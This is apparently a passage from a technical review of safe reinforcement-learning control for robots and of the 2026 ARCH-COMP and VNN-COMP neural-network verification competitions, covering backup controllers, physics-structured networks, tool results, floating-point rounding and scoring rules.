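The backup's guarantee needs an assumption about f that Phy-DRL's theorem leaves implicit. It assumes that V(f) never exceeds a known number κ near the target. Let e be the distance from the target, with V now belonging to the newly computed law. Each step then satisfies

V(e') ≤ αV(e) + (1 + 1/φ)κ,

where φ is a positive number the designer chooses. The first term is the pull of the linear law, and the second is the most the model error can add.

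With α = 0.8, φ = 1 and κ = 0.01, each step satisfies V(e') ≤ 0.8V(e) + 0.02. In the scaled example, with a suitable choice of the remaining constants, V(e) starts below 0.36, and the robot is certainly back in the inner box once V(e) is below 0.16. The bound on V(e) falls below 0.16 in seven steps. With κ = 0.02, the bound levels off at 0.2, so the robot provably stays within its safety limits but may never return to the inner box. With κ above 0.1, the bound levels off above 1, and safety is no longer guaranteed either.

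V is quadratic, so κ grows with the square of the model error. An error only 41% larger raises κ from 0.01 to 0.02, and one 3.2 times as large raises it to 0.1. A patch of ice could easily change the dynamics that much.

Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption won't always hold in snow squalls or natural disasters. Real-DRL therefore estimates the current model error from the measured states and, if it exceeds κ, adds an action to counter it. This makes the system more robust, but the estimate relies on past motion, so when a foot suddenly slips, the error occurs before the system can measure it. A motor already at its limit also can't supply the extra force.

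The theorem also assumes that the state is on the edge of the inner box when the backup starts. But the robot measures its state at intervals, so the state will usually be past the edge by then. If one bad action of the learned controller could carry the state across the whole space between the boxes, the backup would start too late. A full proof would have to bound how far the state can move in one step. Mao and colleagues suggest using reachable sets to detect earlier when a switch is needed.

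### What the backup achieved

On the real A1, Real-DRL stayed safe in the comparison that Phy-DRL failed. After 20 training episodes of 15 seconds each, or five minutes of walking, the team switched off the backup for an episode, and the learned controller was safe by itself. With the backup on, the robot also withstood combinations of disturbances it had not met in training. The disturbances included a kick, a sideways push, a load of about 1.8 kilograms dropped on its back, and a fault that interrupted the computer's commands.

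A second test used a simulated Go2 robot, which had to pass four waypoints while crossing uneven ground with hidden ice and moving obstacles. The team compared controllers chosen after 4,500 training episodes.

| Controller | Outcome | Waypoints | Time (s) | Energy (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with a Lyapunov-based reward | fell | 0 | – | – |
| Phy-DRL | collided | 1 | – | – |
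| Runtime assurance | fell | 2 | – | – |
| Neural Simplex | collided | 2 | – | – |
| Real-DRL's backup alone | finished | 4 | 55.5 | 26.8 |
| Real-DRL | finished | 4 | 45.3 | 21.7 |

The backup alone also finished, so the learned controller wasn't needed for safety, but adding it cut the time by 18% and the energy by 19%. Runtime assurance and neural Simplex also have a model-based backup, and both failed. Mao and colleagues blame such failures on backups whose models no longer fit the surroundings, a problem that updating the model is meant to solve. The published comparison gives only one outcome for each controller, so it is weak evidence of how often any of them would fail.

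Shao's project started from network design and reached the same division of labour. Shao expects that certifying the safety of any deep network will remain a long-term challenge, so the project pairs its physics-based networks with a simple, verified backup.

### Models that conserve energy by construction

Physical structure can also go into a learned model of the dynamics. In a port-Hamiltonian network, which Drgoňa and colleagues describe, one network learns the system's energy H(x) and others learn the matrices in

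ẋ = (J − R)∇H + Gu.

J describes how energy moves between parts of the system, R how friction removes it, and Gu how the control input supplies it. The software builds J as S − Sᵀ and R as LLᵀ from freely trained matrices S and L, so the term with J cancels out of the energy balance and the term with R can never raise the energy. Whatever the weights, the learned energy H never rises faster than the input supplies energy, and without friction or input it stays constant. A plain network lacks this guarantee and could predict that an undriven pendulum swings a little higher each time. However, H may differ from the real energy, and the structure doesn't ensure that the model comes to rest where the real system does.

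Lagrangian networks learn the kinetic and potential energy as functions of positions and speeds, and the equations of motion follow from these. *Data-Driven Physics Embedded Dynamics with Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupeds* (2026) trains one while a walking robot explores by reinforcement learning, then uses it to plan the robot's movements. Such a model has to invert a mass matrix at every step to predict accelerations from motor torques. The planner avoids this by choosing the joint movements first and then computing the torques they need, which cuts the delay by up to a factor of four. It ran in real time on a Unitree Go1 robot on six types of terrain. A more accurate model improves the plans, but the paper doesn't prove that the robot won't fall.

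### A driving planner divided by physical situation

Xiangguo Liu, Chao Huang and colleagues used physical knowledge in 2022 to decide how to divide up a neural driving planner. Their main test was a left turn across oncoming traffic. A car can turn safely before the oncoming car arrives or after it has passed, but not in between. A single network that blends these two options can fail in the same way as a mixture of experts that steer left and right around an obstacle. Their planner therefore has one network for the overall decision and separate networks that plan the motion in each situation. To verify it, they over-approximate the reachable states, splitting them into parts and joining the results. In the left turn and in a motorway merging test, this planner was safer and easier to verify than the baselines. The physical knowledge gives the verifier smaller and smoother pieces to analyse,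 but it doesn't guarantee anything about the networks' outputs, so the safety claim depends on the reachable sets.

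## The 2026 verification competitions: what can be proved about neural controllers

Most teams choose their own test problems and verifier, which makes their proofs hard to compare. Two annual competitions give many verifiers the same problems. ARCH-COMP has a category for neural controllers in closed loop with a physical system, while VNN-COMP mostly tests networks on their own. In 2026, the closed-loop tools proved properties of systems with up to 12 state variables, but only for small networks and over periods of up to 20 seconds. Tools that tested networks on their own could handle one with 138 million weights.

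### Four tools on closed loops

Sasaki and colleagues published the closed-loop results in July 2026. They ran four tools on the same server:

- **CORA**, from the Technical University of Munich, represents sets of states as polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges.
- **CROWN-Reach**, from the University of Illinois, uses bound propagation for the network and Taylor models for the dynamics. It splits the start set and analyses the pieces in parallel.
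- **JuliaReach** also uses Taylor models for the dynamics, but zonotopes for the network.
- **immrax**, from Georgia Tech, computes with intervals and with polytopes, which are sets with flat faces. It can also supply gradients for training.

The 12 benchmarks have two to 12 state variables and cover 0.4 to 40 seconds. No controller has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. Some benchmarks contain several instances, for example with different controllers or starting speeds.

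| Instances | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | 14 | 14 | 4 | 11 |
| Shown to violate the property | 7 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| Open | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 23 | 22 | 6 | 17 |

These totals are not directly comparable, because the tools counted proofs for smaller start sets differently. CORA's 14 proofs include one for a cart-pole, for which it shrank the start set to 40% of its width in each of four variables, or 2.6% of the volume. JuliaReach also proved two properties for smaller start sets, but its results list both as open.

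Eight of CORA's instances, including five of its seven violations, come from one aircraft collision-avoidance system. The property being checked should hold for every acceleration the pilot might choose. The tools instead used a fixed rule in which the pilot always picks the middle option, or always the one that brings the aircraft closer together, so each proof covers only one of these rules.

As in the navigation task, immrax assumes continuous control, which can change the result. In one benchmark, a pendulum's angle must be between 0 and 1 radian from half a second onwards. The other three tools proved this for a controller that acts every 0.05 seconds. With continuous control, immrax found a starting state from which the pendulum reaches that range too late. Its second violation, in attitude control, is doubtful because Sasaki and colleagues list a violation in their table but describe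 the benchmark as verified in the text.

The next table gives the running times of the other three tools on seven instances. A dash means that the tool reported no result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered (s) | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 7.2 s |
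| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 | open | proved, 67 s | proved, 825 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | open |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 10 | proved for a smaller start set, 227 s | open | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | open | – | open |
| Airplane | 12 | 2 | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | violated, 1.9 s |

The number of state variables is a poor guide to how hard a system is to verify. The cart-pole has only four, but its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the over-approximation can build up across 500 decisions in ten seconds.

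The answers have hardly changed since 2025, when the competition used the same 12 benchmarks. The main progress was in speed. JuliaReach, for example, cut its time for the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

### The quadrotor: a proof in 33 seconds

The quadrotor starts within 0.4 metres of the origin along each axis, with a speed of up to 0.4 metres per second in each direction. Its controller has three hidden layers of 64 neurons and acts ten times a second. The controller must bring the quadrotor to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 metres and keep it there, over a five-second horizon.

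CORA uses zonotopes, which preserve the link between each state and its control. A zonotope describes each variable as a centre plus multiples of shared numbers between −1 and 1. The toy car's excess gap x, which starts in [1, 2], becomes x = 1.5 + 0.5a. The controller u = −x then outputs −1.5 − 0.5a, and the next state x + 0.5u is 0.75 + 0.25a. This gives the exact set [0.5, 1], whereas independent intervals gave [0, 1.5]. A polynomial zonotope also allows terms such as a² or ab, which can follow the curved relations in a drone's dynamics.

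CROWN-Reach split the start set into 1,024 pieces and proved the same property in 58 minutes. JuliaReach proved it only for a start set one hundredth as wide in each of six variables, or a trillionth of the volume.

The start set allows only one value for each of the other six variables, because the drone always starts exactly level and without rotation. The proof therefore doesn't cover a drone that a gust has already tilted. The property also concerns only altitude, so the drone could drift sideways into a wall without violating it.

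### Spacecraft docking: stable in simulation, but not proved

The docking spacecraft has only four state variables and linear dynamics. Its controller has two hidden layers of 256 neurons and acts once a second. The speed must stay below a limit that falls as the spacecraft approaches the docking point:

speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · distance,

in metres and seconds. In simulation the controller seems to work, but CORA's computed set grows without control over the 40 seconds.

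Sasaki and colleagues blame the difficulty on the speed limit, which is the only nonlinear property in the competition. The choice of start set probably contributes too. The spacecraft can start 70 metres away along each axis, or 99 metres in total, where the speed limit is 0.403 metres per second. It can start at up to 0.28 metres per second along each axis, or 0.396 in total, so an over-approximation that adds 2% to the speed is too large for a proof. When the JuliaReach team halved the range of starting speeds, the tool proved the property in about seven seconds.

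ReachECO's proofs for a similar docking task covered a far longer horizon, but its cell-based controllers spare the verifier from approximating a network.

### The airplane: a controller that fails

The airplane's controller was trained by imitation. The airplane starts with its three velocities between 0 and 1 and its three angles between 0 and 1 radian. For two seconds, its sideways position must stay between −1 and 1, and no angle may exceed 1 radian in either direction.

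All three tools that tried this benchmark found a violation. JuliaReach started from the corner where all six values are 1, and the airplane's sideways position left the permitted range within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. The equations of motion give an initial sideways speed of 1.27 units per second, so without any sideways force the airplane would take 0.79 seconds to reach the limit. The controller must therefore have pushed it towards the limit.

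A simulated failure isn't quite proof that the controller fails, because the simulator makes small numerical errors. CORA and JuliaReach therefore repeat the failing run with a set-based analysis that bounds those errors. A confirmed failure disproves the property for the full start set, but the controller may still be safe when it starts from most states in that set.

### Networks on their own

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 tools on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 instances. Each instance consists of a network, a set of inputs, a property of the outputs and a time limit. Most benchmarks concern images or other data, but several come from control.

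A certificate lets designers study a closed loop in this format because it needs only a single-step check. They combine the controller, the dynamics and the certificate into one network whose output shows whether the certificate's conditions hold for a given state.

The table shows how many instances six of the tools solved, by proof or counterexample. A dash means the tool solved none or did not take part.

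| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | CORA | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 | 184 | 177 |
| Cersyve, safety certificates | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 | 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Quadrotor, Lyapunov stability | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | – | 9 |
| Nonlinear cruise control | 50 | 50 | 49 | 49 | – | – | 19 |
| Aircraft taxiing from images | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

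The 45 ACAS Xu networks, each with 300 neurons, compute which way a pilot should turn to avoid another aircraft. In the original experiments, some verification instances took days and others never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds each, and α,β-CROWN often takes about two seconds.

Cersyve tests whether a certificate is valid in every state of a bounded region, for systems with two to six state variables. Six of the 12 certificates are valid. Each control task has one certificate from before fine-tuning and one from after, which may explain the even split.

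The quadrotor benchmark uses a controller and Lyapunov function V trained with CT-BaB. It checks the Lyapunov condition on rings of states where V lies between two levels. The condition holds in 68 of the 80 rings, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could prove it for any of them. PyRAT and NNV found only counterexamples. The time limits average about half a minute, so slower tools might succeed with more time. The benchmark replaces the drone's equations of motion with a small ReLU network, so the proofs apply only to that approximation.

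These tools can also check that a network stays within a known distance of a simple linear control law in each region of the state space, as in the taxiing benchmark. A closed-loop verifier can then analyse the linear law plus a bounded error instead of the network.

α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of these concern changes to a single pixel, so they are much narrower than a property of all states. Still, the contrast with ARCH-COMP suggests that network size is not the main obstacle for controllers. A closed-loop proof has to pass through the network and the dynamics again at every step.

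α,β-CROWN came first, as it had in 2025, when Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools. Second place in 2026 went to a newcomer, Vibecheck. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent. It solved 3,108 instances in the main track, against 3,164 for α,β-CROWN, and gave no answer that the judges counted as wrong.

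### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verification algorithms treat a network as an exactly calculated function of real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100 million changes nothing. This means that (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A network adds up many products, and different processors may add them in different orders, so the same network can produce slightly different outputs on two machines.

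This affects a proof in two ways. The running controller does not compute exactly the function that the proof describes, and the verifier also rounds when it computes its bounds. A verifier can keep its bounds valid by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers state that it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor rather than a graphics processor.

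If a car provably keeps a metre more than the minimum gap, a rounding error of a millionth of a metre makes no difference. Rounding does matter when a property holds by only a small margin, as Lyapunov conditions do near the target.

### The 2026 rule on counterexamples

Nobody knows the right answer to most VNN-COMP instances in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another a violation, the tool reporting the violation has to supply a counterexample, and the judges run the network on it. Tools gain 10 points for a correct answer and lose 150 for a wrong one.

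Earlier competitions allowed small numerical violations of the constraints, including those on the input. One tool could prove the exact property while another found a counterexample just outside the permitted inputs, and both contradictory answers could count as correct. The 2026 rule allows no tolerance on the input and treats the output in two ways.

Suppose inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and an output of 1 or more violates the property.

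| Submitted input | Output in the judges' run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00001 | 1.2 | rejected, because the input is outside the permitted range |
| 0.7 | 1.00002 | full points, and tools that reported a proof lose 150 |
| 0.7 | 0.99995 | full points, but no penalty for tools that reported a proof |

The third case covers outputs that fall short of a violation by at most 0.0001. It protects a tool whose own calculation gave, say, 1.00001 for the same input.

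Two tools can therefore give contradictory answers on the same instance and both earn points. The cruise control benchmark has 50 instances. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 of them, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported violations for 17, so at least one instance received both answers. No tool lost points, which the tolerance on outputs would explain.

The judges' run also uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can't prove what the exact function does. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues saw counterexamples that violated a property on some hardware but not on others. The judges fixed the software versions in 2026, which makes their decisions repeatable, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on numerical details.

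### Wrong answers

The following table counts answers that the judges marked as wrong, including reported violations without a valid counterexample. The benchmarks differed between the two years, so the numbers do not show a trend.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 20 | 1 |
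| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 0 |

Agate's developer blames its large total of wrong answers on a late bug that garbled the tool's counterexamples, so that total is a poor measure of false proofs. On the five control benchmarks above, only Agate, ACT and nnenum gave wrong answers.

The rule exposes a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample, so a tool can earn points for properties it has not proved. SobolBox, for example, samples a network's outputs, searches for extreme values and reports a proof if it finds no violation. Its developer says this method is not sound. In 2026 SobolBox still earned points for 115 "proofs" on ACAS Xu and 59 on the taxiing benchmark, with no penalty on either. Those answers were probably all correct, since other tools reported at least as many proofs.

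A harder case is a benchmark of 200 properties of image classifiers, from which the designers had removed any instance where they could find a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200, in about a second each, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT's method may be much better, or some of its proofs may be false, but the scoring gave it full points in either case.

Some benchmarks address this problem directly. One contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches rarely find. NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on it, and α,β-CROWN gave its only wrong answer there. Another consists of logic puzzles with known answers, translated into networks. SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on it, and CORA gave one.

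### What a separate proof checker would add

As a more general remedy, Ladner and colleagues name the long-term goal of requiring every tool to write out its proofs so that a separate program can check them. Checking a proof can be much simpler than finding one. Suppose a verifier has shown that, on some piece of the input set, the output y is at most 2x and x is at most 0.4. A violation requires y to be at least 1. Doubling the second inequality and adding it to the first gives y ≤ 0.8, which rules out a violation, and the written proof only needs to record that step. The checker can repeat the arithmetic for every piece, using exact fractions. It must also confirm that the pieces cover the whole input set and that the starting inequalities follow from the network's weights.

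Users would then have to trust only the small checker, not a large verifier full of optimised code for graphics processors. The checker would catch both programming errors and rounding errors in the verifier. It wouldn't account for rounding in the controller itself, so the verifier would have to prove the property with a margin larger than the controller's possible rounding error. For a closed loop, the written proof would also have to cover how the physical system moves between control decisions.
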